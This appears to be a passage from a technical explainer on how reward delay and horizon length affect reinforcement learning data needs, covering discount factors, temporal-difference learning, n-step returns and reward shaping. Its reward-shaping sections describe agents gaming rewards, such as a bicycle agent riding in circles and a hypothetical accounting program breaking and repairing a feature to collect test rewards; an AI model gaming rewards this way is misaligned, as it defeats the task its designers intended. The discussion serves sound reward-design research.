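A low γ therefore helps partly by making the agent rely less on its own estimates, and the advantage shrinks as those estimates improve. This makes the advantage a poor reason to lower the estimated cost of a very large training run. It may last longer where the agent cannot observe the whole state, since *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) found that shorter planning horizons were especially likely to help there.

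### Labelling digits with a needlessly long horizon

Forecasters need to know how much more data a learner must collect as its horizon grows, which Hilton and colleagues measured in their toy image-labelling task. At every step, the agent sees a random handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard set of labelled images. It names the digit and immediately gets a reward of 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Its answer does not affect the next digit, and the task never ends.

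An agent with γ = 0 loses nothing here. With a longer horizon, the algorithm also credits each answer with points from later answers, which are pure noise. Hilton and colleagues controlled the amount of noise by setting

γ = 1 − 2/(h + 1)

for values of h from 1 to 256, so γ ranged from 0 to 0.992. With this definition, h is about twice the usual discount horizon of 1/(1 − γ). They also switched off bootstrapping, by setting a parameter called λ to 1. The networks had between about 60,000 and 30 million parameters, and each trained on up to 34 million digits.

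The noise is easy to calculate because the steps are independent. If a single reward has variance v, the discounted rewards from all later steps have variance

(γ² + γ⁴ + γ⁶ + …) × v = ¼(h + 1/h − 2) × v

This quantity is zero for h = 1 and about 63 times v for h = 256, and it produces the h + 1/h − 2 term in the variance of the policy gradient. Doubling the batch size cancels a doubling of that variance, so the data needed should be a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to h.

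The number of digits needed to reach 99 per cent accuracy fitted the line less well for short horizons and large networks. At the shortest horizons, the number fell as h increased. Hilton and colleagues suspect that a problem with their training settings caused this.

The fixed part turns out to be large. One can calculate from their fitted curves how much compute makes a network of a given size the most efficient choice. For h = 256 it is only about two to five times as much as for h = 1, depending on the size of the network. A made-up rule with similar proportions, in which the data needed are 100 + h, shows how the benefit of a shorter horizon runs out:

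| Horizon cut from | to | Data needed fall from | to | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10,100 | 1,100 | 9.2 times |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1,100 | 200 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 10 | 200 | 110 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 1 | 110 | 101 | 1.1 times |

Cotra's formula would give a tenfold saving in every row. Once the horizon is short, the network uses most of its data to learn what a seven looks like, and it needs that data no matter how soon the rewards arrive.

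*Enrichment-Oriented Virtual Screening of Perovskite Solar Cells through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the same problem in a more practical task, where an agent searches for promising solar-cell materials. With γ = 0.99, three algorithms stayed near the level of random choice, but the policies improved in runs with a lower γ. The value function explained 92 to 94 per cent of the variance in its targets at γ = 0.99, so it was not the obstacle. However, the paper calculates that the part of the signal that depends on the agent's choice is a hundred times smaller at γ = 0.99 than at γ = 0. It offers this only as a possible mechanism, because other parts of the algorithms rescale the signal before using it.

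### From digits to Dota 2

Hilton and colleagues made the same measurements on three Procgen games and a one-against-one version of Dota 2. To use compute efficiently, a model of a given size had to train about 2,000 times as long on Dota 2 as on digits with h = 1. They consider a longer horizon a plausible reason for the gap. For comparison, models that generate small images need about 20 times as much training as models that generate text.

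Delay is unlikely to be the whole reason for the 2,000-fold increase. If the line for the digits also held for Dota 2, an increase that large would require an h of more than 100,000 steps, and a 20-minute game would need about a hundred decisions a second to last that long. This extrapolation is crude because the fixed part also differs between tasks. But that difference is itself a reason to doubt that delay explains the whole increase, since there is far more to learn in Dota 2 than in recognizing ten digits, even without any delay.

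Hilton and colleagues name several other confounders. Networks of different designs perform different numbers of operations per parameter, although the researchers doubt that this could explain such a large gap. They didn't tune a separate learning-rate schedule for each compute budget, the larger digit networks were still under-trained at the longest horizons, and learning curves in reinforcement learning are noisy. They therefore trust their qualitative conclusions more than the fitted constants.

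These results partly support the biological-anchors forecast. Lengthening the horizon mainly changed how much compute a model of a given size needed, not how fast that need grew with model size, as one would expect if H is a plain multiplier. The compute needed also varied by orders of magnitude between environments, so a very large multiplier is at least possible. But part of the compute doesn't grow with the horizon, so multiplying a short-horizon task's compute by H overstates the compute needed for a longer horizon, other things being equal.

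Uncertainty about how model size scales with compute may matter as much as the horizon. In these experiments, the most efficient model size grew as compute raised to a power between about 0.4 and 0.8. A model a million times larger would need about 10^7.5 times as much compute if the power is 0.8, but 10^12 times as much if it is 0.5. That difference of four and a half orders of magnitude is larger than the difference between Cotra's short and medium horizon ranges.

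The digit task involves no exploration or rare rewards, and rare rewards could increase the data needed well beyond the line. The task also doesn't show the drawback of a low γ, because its steps are independent and no answer has a delayed effect for the agent to miss.

Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, tested predictions at up to 100 times the compute used to fit them, but did not vary the horizon. In both of their games, the most efficient model size, measured in operations per frame, grew as roughly the 0.43 to 0.44 power of compute. Results in one game, Craftax, temporarily departed from the trend. Agents first learned to fight enemies, then stopped fighting once they learned to enter a dungeon for a larger reward. During this switch, a smaller model overtook a larger one, apparently because the agents were replacing a skill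 instead of adding one. Zheng and colleagues doubt that a single scaling law fits every environment, which also counts against applying a multiplier from digits to company projects.

### Capping the number of steps

Engineers can also shorten the horizon by ending episodes early. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) trained language-model agents on WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites, with a limit of 5, 10 or 20 actions per episode. Agents with a limit of 20 learned more slowly, which the paper attributes to noisy credit assignment. After several rounds of training, these agents began to recover, and on complex sites that required exploration they did better than agents with shorter limits. On simpler sites, the limit made little difference.

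One way to get both benefits is to start with a low turn limit and raise it during training. *Long-MDR* (2026) raises the limit to 75 turns for agents that search for information, because agents early in training mostly use extra turns to prolong a failed search. In a run that allowed 75 turns from the start, performance on held-out tasks began to fall as training continued.

Practice on short tasks doesn't reliably improve performance on long ones. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), a small language model learned from worked examples to complete every four-step task in the test. It completed only 25 per cent of the eight-step tasks and none of the sixteen-step ones, although training on tasks of the same length as those tested improved the results. These runs can't show how much more data the longer tasks require, because a fixed budget of 800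 example actions covers 200 four-step tasks but only 50 sixteen-step ones, and longer tasks also give the model more accumulated material to track.

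## Experiments on learning from predicted outcomes

A low discount factor shortens the horizon by leaving out late rewards. Temporal-difference (TD) learning includes late rewards without waiting for them. It trains each prediction of the return on the learner's prediction one step later, which is the simplest form of bootstrapping. A Monte Carlo learner instead waits until the episode ends and trains every prediction on the observed return.

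### The update

Suppose the learner moves from state s to state s′ and gets the reward r. TD learning then changes the value function V by the rule

V(s) ← V(s) + α × [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The expression in square brackets is the prediction error, and α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. For the bad edit that lowered the accounting program's value from 0.7 to 0.4, the prediction error is −0.3 if there is no reward and γ is 1. With α = 0.1, the update lowers the earlier state's value from 0.7 to 0.67. A Monte Carlo learner uses the observed return instead of r + γV(s′), so it doesn't update any values until the verdict.

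Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, compares temporal-difference (TD) learning with conventional learning using the example of a forecaster who predicts every day whether it will rain on Saturday. If the forecast is 50 per cent on Monday and 75 per cent on Tuesday, a TD method immediately raises the forecast for days like Monday. The conventional method waits until Saturday, then raises or lowers it depending on whether it rained. Arthur Samuel's checkers program had used the idea behind TD learning in 1959, and psychologists had used it to model conditioning in animals, but Sutton gave the first proof that a TD method converges to the right predictions.

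At the start of training the predictions contain no information, so the learner still needs real rewards. The influence of those rewards then spreads backwards to the predictions for earlier states. Suppose every episode passes through states D, E and F and ends with a reward of 1. All three values start at 0.5, and α is also 0.5.

| After episode | V(D) | V(E) | V(F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
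| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.875 |
| 3 | 0.563 | 0.75 | 0.938 |

The reward moves back one state per episode. At that rate, a verdict on the accounting software would take 6,000 attempts to affect the value of the first state. A learner that stores its attempts can instead replay them from the last step to the first, which carries the verdict back to the first state in a single pass.

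### Eight episodes and two answers

A well-known textbook example has two states, A and B, and eight recorded episodes. One episode starts in A, moves to B with a reward of 0, and ends with another reward of 0. The other seven start in B and end after a single reward, which is 1 in six of them and 0 in the other.

Both methods give V(B) = 0.75, because six of the eight visits to B earned 1. Monte Carlo estimates V(A) as the average return after visits to A. There was one such visit and its return was 0, so V(A) = 0. TD estimates V(A) as the reward on leaving A plus the value of the next state, so V(A) = 0 + 0.75 = 0.75.

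The Monte Carlo answer fits the recorded returns as closely as possible, and for A it fits them perfectly. TD learning in effect builds the simplest model of the process that matches the data and gives the correct values for that model. In this model, A always leads to B, and B yields a reward of 1 three times in four. If what happens after B doesn't depend on how the learner got there, the TD answer will predict future episodes better, because it estimates A's value from eight visits to B, while Monte Carlo uses only one.

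That condition can fail. Sutton describes a game position that loses 90 per cent of the time. A player reaches it from a position that nobody has seen before, and happens to win. The Monte Carlo method rates the new position as a certain win, while TD learning gives it roughly a 10 per cent chance of winning. TD learning's estimate is usually closer to the truth, but it would be wrong if players who reach the bad position from the new one always win, because TD learning ignores how a player reached a position.

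### Where the saving comes from

How much data this saves depends on how often different attempts pass through the same states. Cheikhi and Russo (2023), in *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*, derived the exact saving for a table of values, a fixed policy and a large number of episodes. They divide the mean squared error of the TD estimate for state s by that of the Monte Carlo estimate, and show that the ratio approaches

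C(s) = average, over later states s′, of (visits to s′ that come after s) / (all visits to s′)

The average gives most weight to states that the learner often reaches from s and where chance strongly affects what follows. If one in a hundred visits to such states comes through s, TD learning uses about a hundred times as much evidence about them as those visits alone provide.

Their example is a shop that tests 100 versions of a web page. Suppose each version gets 10,000 visitors, 1 per cent of them click through to a checkout page, and 5 per cent of those buy. Each version then makes about 5 sales, so the Monte Carlo estimate of its sales has a typical error of 45 per cent. TD learning multiplies the version's click rate, estimated from its own 100 clicks, by a sale rate estimated from the 10,000 clicks on all the versions. Its typical error is 11 per cent. With these figures C(s) is 0.059,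 so the Monte Carlo method would need 17 times as many visitors to match that.

Cheikhi and Russo also ran simulations in which each episode passed through up to 120 layers of five states, with 2,000 episodes per data set. The squared error of the TD estimates was about five times smaller than that of the Monte Carlo estimates, as expected when five starting states feed the same later states. For the *difference* in value between two starting states, it was up to 100 times smaller. The Monte Carlo error in this difference grew in proportion to the length of the episode, while the TD error didn't grow.

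The reason is that both starting states soon lead to the same later states. Any error in the value of a shared later state affects both estimates equally, so subtracting one from the other removes it. Cheikhi and Russo prove that the error in the difference depends on the crossing time, roughly the number of steps before the two paths reach a common state, and not on the length of the task.

To choose between actions, a learner needs to know how their outcomes differ, and Cotra's H also concerns a comparison, between a model and a slightly changed copy. This result is therefore the best theoretical reason to think that bootstrapping could shorten H itself. But the crossing time is short only if the effects of a choice soon disappear, and two versions of the accounting software that differ by one edit may stay different until the end of the project. In another simulation, Cheikhi and Russo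 made the paths take longer to meet, and the saving shrank. When the paths met only at the end of the episode, both methods gave identical estimates.

Learning from predictions can also accumulate errors, because a wrong prediction becomes the target for the prediction before it. If each update adds an error of 0.001 in the same direction and γ is 1, the errors add up to 6 over 6,000 edits, on a task whose return cannot exceed 1. Cheikhi and Russo's result does not include this error because it uses a table, which can hold the correct value for every state. They point out that for function approximators that can't do this, the older guarantees do not rule out TD learning settling on less accurate values than Monte Carlo would.

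### Settings between the two

A learner doesn't have to choose between one step and the whole episode. An n-step return uses n observed rewards and then a prediction:

Gₙ = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿV(sₙ)

The n-step return is the TD target when n = 1 and the Monte Carlo return when n is the length of the episode. With a larger n, fewer predictions are built on other predictions, but the return includes more of the randomness of real outcomes. Over 6,000 edits, a 100-step return needs a chain of 60 predictions instead of the 6,000 needed when n = 1.

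The λ-return is a weighted average of all the n-step returns, in which each has λ times the weight of the one before:

(1 − λ) × (G₁ + λG₂ + λ²G₃ + …)

Setting λ to 0 gives one-step TD learning, and setting it to 1 gives the Monte Carlo return. Generalized advantage estimation applies the same idea to the policy gradient. Where the plain version multiplies each change by the return minus the predicted return, this method uses a sum of prediction errors,

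δ₁ + γλδ₂ + (γλ)²δ₃ + …

where δ₁ is the prediction error for the step just taken, δ₂ the error for the next step, and so on. With λ = 1, the predictions in the middle cancel and the sum is again the return minus the predicted return. With λ = 0.95 and γ = 1, an error that occurs 100 steps later has a weight of only 0.6 per cent. The examiner's verdict then has almost no direct effect on earlier edits, and reaches them only through the value function.

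Sutton compared values of λ on a random walk. The walk has five states in a row. It starts in the middle, and every step goes left or right with equal probability until the walk leaves the row. The learner predicts the chance of leaving on the right from each state, which is 1/6, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 and 5/6 from left to right. Sutton generated 100 training sets of ten walks each.

When the learner went over the same ten walks until its predictions stopped changing, λ = 0 had the smallest error and λ = 1, the Monte Carlo setting, had the largest. Sutton's original chart of these errors was wrong, and the scale of the corrected chart in the *Erratum* runs only from 0.19 to 0.25. If the squared error is inversely proportional to the number of walks, reducing the error from 0.25 to 0.19 would take less than twice as much data. When the learner saw each walk only once, the best λ was about 0.3, because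 λ = 0 spreads the outcome back slowly. λ = 1 again had the largest error, whatever the learning rate.

### Delayed rewards in a three-dimensional maze

These results come from tables and small linear models. *TD or not TD* (Amiranashvili et al., 2018) repeated the comparison with deep networks that learn from images. In its main task, an agent walks through a first-person maze and gets a reward of 1 for each health kit it picks up. Its health keeps falling, and the score is its health at the end of a one-minute episode.

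TD learning did better with 20-step returns than with shorter or longer ones in all three environments where the return length was varied. The TD agents were compared with a Monte Carlo agent that predicts rewards over at most the next 32 steps and trains only on observed rewards. Because it ignores later rewards, it avoids most of the noise of a full return.

They also delayed the rewards without changing the maze, which is the kind of test forecasters need. Every agent trained for 60 million steps.

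| Delay | Loss of score, Monte Carlo and 20-step TD | Loss of score, 5-step TD |
|---|---|---|
| 2 steps (0.2 seconds) | 8 to 12% | 30 to 40% |
| 8 steps (about 1 second) | 30 to 70% | agents rarely survive the episode |
| 32 steps | nearly everything | nearly everything |

The Monte Carlo agent lost the least. A one-second delay did a lot of damage, but the set-up exaggerates the effect, so the result is less bad for hundred-hour projects than it looks. The agents received only the current image and a few measurements, so after picking up a kit they could not tell that a reward was coming. Bootstrapping depends on the agent recognising that its situation has improved, and here the situation looked the same as before. The accounting program can read its own code, so its progress is visible well before the verdict. The table also shows how much score was lost for a fixed amount of training,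 not how much extra training would make up for the delay.

Another variant is closer to the accounting project, because the episode ended at the first health kit and the only reward came at the end. In this variant, the Monte Carlo agent scored 43.3 and 20-step TD learning scored 75.9. The Monte Carlo agent used a window of 32 steps, so the final reward played no part in most of its updates. When the episode ended at the second kit instead, the gap narrowed, with the Monte Carlo agent scoring 64.0 and TD learning 75.5.

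The Monte Carlo agent did surprisingly well in other tests. It kept up with 20-step TD learning even when kits were so sparse that a human player needed 44 steps on average to get from one to the next, which is longer than the agent's window. It also coped better than TD learning with noisy rewards and with mazes whose walls changed appearance after every episode. TD learning did better in simple grid worlds and on most of the five Atari games.

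Amiranashvili and colleagues think the explanation lies in perception. A network that learns from images must first learn which features matter, and observed rewards are more reliable targets for this than the network's own early predictions. To test the idea, they trained networks with each method on a combat game, froze the layers that process the image, and retrained only the top two layers. Agents made 32 to 35 kills per episode with image layers from Monte Carlo training and 18 to 20 with image layers from TD training, whichever method retrained the top two layers. If this is right, bootstrapping may be a poor way to learn to interpret a situation but a better way to learn to estimate its value. A pretrained model has already learned much of the interpretation.

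### A billion steps of robot data

In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) asked whether enough data would overcome the errors of bootstrapping. They used simulated robots and offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns only from a fixed set of recordings. The four tasks were moving eight cubes into place, solving two sizes of a button puzzle called Lights Out with a robot arm, and steering a humanoid through a giant maze. Scripts that performed random movements produced between one million and one billion recorded steps for each task, while data sets in this field usually have about one million.

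Park and colleagues removed other difficulties where they could, giving the agents exact positions instead of images and using test goals that resembled those in the data. Even so, none of four standard methods solved all four tasks with a billion steps. All four methods failed completely on the task with eight cubes, and their success rates on the other tasks often levelled off far below 100 per cent. Making the network 35 times larger, with 591 million parameters, improved results on some tasks but didn't solve them. Changing the learning rate, batch size, architecture and several other settings didn't solve them either.

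The same methods could solve versions with fewer objects, which shows that the recording scripts produced usable data. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the horizon, because eight cubes also have many more arrangements than two. To isolate it, Park and colleagues built a much simpler task with a row of H states. In each state, one of two actions moves the agent one state forward and the other sends it back to the start. They call this a combination lock, but the agent always sees where it is, as in the corridor with 20 junctions. The data covered every state evenly, so the results didn't depend on exploration.

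Park and colleagues trained one-step and 64-step versions of the same algorithm on rows of 256 to 4,096 states. The one-step version's performance fell faster as the rows got longer. Its predictions were about as consistent with one another as the 64-step version's, but they were much further from the true values, and the errors grew with distance from the end of the row. Small errors adding up from one prediction to the next would produce this pattern. With 4,096 states, they can add up over 4,096 predictions in the one-step version, compared with 64 in the 64-step version. Larger networks and slower learning made little difference, although Park and colleagues say they can't rule out that the one-step version would work with some other setting.

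The same change helped the robots. With the network and the objective unchanged, n-step returns raised the success rates on many of the tasks and also the level at which they flattened out. But the policy itself has to cope with distance too, since the best next movement towards a far-off goal depends on everything in between. The method SHARSA therefore divides decisions between two levels:

- A high-level policy, which imitates the recordings, proposes several subgoals, each of them a state that the agent might reach n steps later.
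- A value function, trained on n-step returns, picks the most promising subgoal.
- A low-level policy, also trained by imitation, chooses the movements that lead there.

SHARSA and a variant that also uses a value function at the lower level were the only methods with more than trivial success on all four tasks. With eight cubes, only methods with a high-level policy had any success. But no method mastered all four tasks, and more data sometimes made the results worse. Training on n-step returns assumes that the recorded behaviour is nearly optimal over short stretches, which will often not be true of recordings of real work.

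A plateau is a bigger problem for a forecaster than a large multiplier, because Cotra's formula assumes that enough data will eventually produce success. In these experiments, a thousandfold increase in data often did not. However, the results apply most directly to learning from fixed recordings. An agent that can act on its own predictions will find out when it has overrated an action, and can correct the value before the error spreads.

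Using two levels also shortens the chain of predictions but does not remove it. Park and colleagues suggest replacing TD learning altogether, for instance with learned world models or methods adapted from shortest-path algorithms. A shortest-path method can estimate a long route by joining estimates for its two halves, so 4,096 steps take 12 rounds of joining instead of 4,096 updates in a row. Errors in the two halves would still add up, so fewer rounds do not guarantee accurate values.

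### Language models with and without a value function

In 2025 and 2026, many recipes for training language models by trial and error left out the value function. In these recipes, the model attempts the same problem several times, and the algorithm compares each score with the group's average. If a pass scores 1, a failure scores 0, and three of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.375. Every token in a passing attempt then counts as 0.625 better than expected, and every token in a failing attempt as 0.375 worse. Engineers don't have to train a second network to predict scores, so they also avoid that network's errors. But good and bad steps within an attempt get the same credit.

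Cheikhi and Russo's analysis helps to explain why a value function may add little here. If the shop's records of the checkout page include which version of the web page each visitor came from, the versions no longer share a state, and TD learning loses its whole advantage. Similarly, a language model's state is all the text so far, so two attempts that begin differently never share a state, and TD learning with a table of values would gain nothing from them. A neural network can still gain something if it gives similar values to different drafts that are equally close to a solution, but the gain depends on how well the network generalizes. The chain is also long, since an answer of 10,000 tokens has more than twice as many steps as the longest row in Park and colleagues' test.

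Restarting from the middle of an attempt and averaging the results, as in Jia and colleagues' analysis, estimates the value of that state without a learned function, but it takes a lot of computation. If the true chance of passing is 0.5, nine continuations give an estimate with a typical error of 0.17, and reducing that error to 0.02 takes 625. That may be feasible for a mathematics problem, but for the accounting project, 625 continuations from the halfway point would take more than 31,000 hours of work to judge a single state. The program would also need an exact copy of everything it had been working with.

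A learned value function can therefore help most on long tasks. Eight attempts at the accounting project take 800 hours and produce eight pass-or-fail results. If all eight fail, the group average is zero and the model learns nothing from them. A value function trained on many other projects could still detect that one attempt was nearly finished when a particular edit broke it, and attribute the failure to that edit.

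Whether a value function can do this depends on how accurately it measures small changes, and its overall accuracy is a poor guide to that. A value function that can tell easy projects from hard ones may predict most verdicts correctly and still contain no information about single edits. Suppose an edit lowers the chance of passing from 0.50 to 0.45. If the value function is 0.1 too high both before and after the edit, the errors cancel and the measured drop of 0.05 is exact. If the two errors are independent and typically 0.1 each, the measured drop has a typical error of 0.14, almost three times the effect. That is still much less noisy than a pass-or-fail verdict alone, which has a typical deviation of 0.5, so averaging out the noise would take about a twelfth as many examples of such an edit. But if the value function is consistently wrong in the same direction about edits of this kind,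 averaging won't help, and the model will learn to make the edits that its value function scores too highly.

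## Experiments on adding rewards along the way

With reward shaping, an engineer who knows something about the task can reward progress from the first episode, whereas a program that bootstraps has to learn its value function from its own experience.

In the corridor with 20 junctions, an agent that turns at random needs about a million episodes to reach the reward at the far end. Suppose every correct turn also gives a bonus reward of 1. An agent that repeats rewarded turns and otherwise guesses makes one wrong guess per junction on average, so it reaches the far end after about 21 episodes.

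The bonus is harmless here only because the agent can't turn back. If it could, it might walk back and forth past the first junction, collect the bonus every time and never finish.

### Bonuses that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that removes this temptation. The engineer chooses a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to every state. The bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is

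F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the corridor, Φ could be the number of junctions the agent has passed. With γ = 1, passing a junction then adds 1 to the reward, and going back past it subtracts 1.

Over an episode of T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because every term in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus. If the engineer sets Φ to 0 at the end of every episode, the total is −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent did in between. In effect, the last step takes back everything the agent collected on the way, and only the real reward still separates a good episode from a bad one.

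The proof extends this to every state. Let Q(s, a) be the return that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. Then

Q(s, a) = average of [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)]

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the brackets:

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = average of [r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ × max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

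This is the same equation for the task with the bonus, with Q − Φ in place of Q. The bonus therefore lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling all the rewards, any other kind of change can make a worse policy look best, unless the engineer knows more about the environment.

### A bicycle that rode in circles

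In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) tried to train an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, according to their account as quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. It earned rewards on the part of each lap that led towards the goal and received no penalty on the rest.

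No potential function can produce such rewards. With γ = 1, bonuses of the form F add up to zero around any closed loop, because the agent ends in the state where it began, but here the total for every lap was positive.

Klassen reproduces the mistake in a row of four states with a goal at the end. Each move along the row earns −1, and the final move into the goal earns 100. If a move forward also earns a bonus of 3, a step forward and a step back together earn 2 − 1 = 1, so an agent that repeats them for long enough earns more than the 100 for reaching the goal. If the bonus instead comes from a potential that rises by 3 from each state to the next, the step back earns −4, and the two steps together earn −2, the same as without a bonus.

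*Shaping* (Parr, 2024) describes a similar failure in robot soccer, where a reward for getting the ball leads the robot to touch it over and over without trying to score. If the accounting program earned a reward for each test it passed and lost nothing for failing one, it could collect rewards by repeatedly breaking and repairing a single feature. A potential equal to the number of tests the software currently passes would remove this incentive.

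Accounts differ on how far engineers follow the theorem. Parr's lecture notes say that everybody changed their approach to shaping after the 1999 paper. *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) reports that practitioners rarely use potential-based bonuses and mostly rely on hand-made rewards that may be biased, as in the Dota 2 program OpenAI Five.

### Why the ideal potential contains the answer

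The best potential function is V, the value function of the best policy. With Φ = V, the shaped reward for an action is r + γV(s′) − V(s), which averages zero for the best action and less than zero for any worse one. The immediate shaped reward is then enough to identify the best action, even if the agent's own updates use γ = 0. The shaped reward is the same as the prediction error in TD learning, except that the engineer supplies the value function.

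*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that, in tabular Q-learning, shaping bonuses have the same effect as a change in the initial action values. It compares a learner that receives the bonuses with one that receives none but starts with the potential Φ(s) added to its value for every action in state s. Given the same experiences, both change their values by the same amounts, and under the usual rules for choosing actions, they choose each action with the same probability. The potential is therefore an initial guess at the value function. A bad guess can't change which policy is best, but it can slow learning. In tasks with a single goal, initial values that are too low can make the time to the first success exponential in the number of states and actions, while in deterministic environments, initial values that are too high keep that time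 polynomial.

Because the bonuses cancel, algorithms that wait for the full return gain much less from them. With γ = 1, the bonuses after state s add up to −Φ(s) whatever happens next, so they only subtract a baseline, which the policy gradient already does with its predicted return. In language model recipes that compare several attempts at one problem, every attempt starts from the same state, so the bonuses shift all the totals by the same amount and the comparison doesn't change. Bonuses that don't cancel can give such a method information before its first success, but they also bring back the risk that the agent will go in circles to collect them.

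### Leaving half the maze unexplored

Shaping can also reduce the amount of data an agent needs by steering it away from areas not worth exploring. Gupta and colleagues consider an agent that starts in the middle of a maze, with the goal somewhere to one side. Without shaping, the agent has to explore both sides.

They modified UCBVI, an algorithm that raises its estimates for actions it has seldom tried. The increase is proportional to the largest possible return and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tries. The modified algorithm also receives an approximate value function Ṽ and a factor β, chosen so that the true value of a state never exceeds βṼ. It scales the increase to Ṽ instead and caps every estimate at βṼ.

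Suppose going left is worth 0.9 and Ṽ is 0.5 for the first state on the right. If β is 1.5, the cap on the right is 0.75, so the agent soon stops going right and never explores the states reachable only from there. If β is 1.9, the cap is 0.95, so the hint doesn't rule out the right side.

Gupta and colleagues measured regret, the total shortfall from the best policy over all episodes. The main term of their bound grows with the square root of the number of states the hint doesn't rule out. Halving that number halves the episodes needed to reach a given average shortfall. The hint also replaces one factor of H, the number of steps, with the largest value of βṼ. If the total reward is at most 1, this reduction is large, but an algorithm could get much of it from the cap on total reward alone.

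In simulated mazes, the shaped algorithm had the lowest regret, and the caps usually helped more than the smaller increases did. The algorithm gained much more in a double corridor, where it could rule out a useless side, than in a single corridor, where all exploration leads the same way. The paper reports learning curves but no overall speed-up figure. Gupta and colleagues made each hint by multiplying the true optimal values by random factors, which required solving the maze first. The simulations therefore show how much a slightly wrong answer helps. Very inaccurate hints slowed learning considerably in the corridors.

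### Finding the actions that earned the reward

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) describes a method intended to give early rewards without an engineer's hints. The method uses finished episodes to train an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence step by step and keeps a memory of it. After every step, the network predicts the return of the whole episode. The reward for a step is the change in that prediction, and a correction at the end makes the rewards add up to the observed return.

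If the network's prediction for an accounting project falls from 0.6 to 0.3 at edit 212, that edit gets a reward of −0.3, and the reward at the end is only the part of the return that the network failed to predict. Each episode's total reward stays the same, so the best policy does too. RUDDER moves the reward itself, whereas potential-based shaping leaves the late reward in place and adds bonuses. RUDDER also avoids long chains of predictions, since the network trains directly on observed returns.

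In a task called The Choice, only the first action matters. The agent picks one of two branches and then moves at random, and the final score combines a bonus for the better branch with contributions from the states it happened to visit. The table gives the average number of episodes needed to learn the right choice. (Its original caption names a different task, but the accompanying text and the methods match The Choice.)

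| Delay in steps | RUDDER | Monte Carlo | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,520 | 10,921 | 66,141 |
| 20 | 3,814 | 22,911 | 171,572 |
| 35 | 3,850 | 50,464 | 383,422 |

As the delay lengthens, RUDDER's advantage over Monte Carlo learning grows from about 3 times to 13 times, and its advantage over Q-learning from 19 times to 100 times. Arjona-Medina and colleagues describe the speed-ups as exponential in the delay, but these figures don't show that. Monte Carlo learning needs 2.1 times as many episodes when the delay doubles from 10 to 20, and 2.5 times as many when it doubles again to 40. If the growth were exponential, the second factor would be the square of the first, or about 4.4. Monte Carlo learning's data requirement grows only a little faster than the delay, which is roughly what Cotra's multiplier assumes. RUDDER removes nearly all of that growth.

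The task suits the method, however, because the record includes every random visit that adds noise to the score. The network can therefore learn how much each visit contributes and stop crediting that amount to the first choice. It couldn't do this if the noise came from something outside the record, such as the mood of the examiner of the accounting software.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues also compared RUDDER with potential-based shaping on a task called Trace-Back. Two particular opening moves give a reward of −50 at first but 150 at the end, while any others give 50 immediately. With a delay of 10 steps, RUDDER needed 1,186 episodes, Q-learning without shaping needed 44,017, and the best of three versions of the original shaping method needed 37,033. The potentials came from the network's own predictions, so these results are little evidence of how many episodes an engineer's knowledge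 would have saved. The researchers left Monte Carlo learning out of the comparison, and they note that it solves this task very quickly.

The gains were far smaller on 52 Atari games, where the researchers added RUDDER to PPO. The combination learned faster than PPO alone on 32 games and finished with a higher score on 29. If each game were a fair coin toss, it would finish ahead on at least 29 about one time in four. Scores improved considerably on four games the researchers had selected because their rewards are delayed. In one of them, Bowling, the reward comes only at the end of the episode, and the network moved it to the actions that steer the ball.

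Counting episodes also leaves out the computation needed to train the LSTM. The network has trouble with very long sequences, and in the Atari games it worked on stretches of 500 frames, far fewer than the 6,000 edits in the accounting program. If every attempt fails, there is also no reward to move to earlier steps.

Later methods are often simpler. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes one that fits step rewards by least squares, as Jia and colleagues do. Another gives every step an equal share of the return. That share arrives early, but within a single attempt, the edit that broke the tax calculation gets the same reward as the one that fixed it.

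### Who supplies the knowledge

In the corridor, nearly all of the saving comes from knowledge supplied in advance. To place the 20 bonuses, the engineer has to know the correct answer to all 20 left-or-right choices, which is the whole solution. An agent given those answers would need one episode instead of 21. The hints in Gupta and colleagues' mazes also came from the solution.

Engineers can sometimes design a potential without knowing the best move in each position. Ng and colleagues tested one on an open grid where each attempted move succeeded 80 per cent of the time. As Klassen explains, they estimated the value of each square as minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8. This estimate requires only a rough map and a guess at how often moves fail. On another grid, where the agent had to collect flags in a fixed order, the potential also used the number of flags collected so far.

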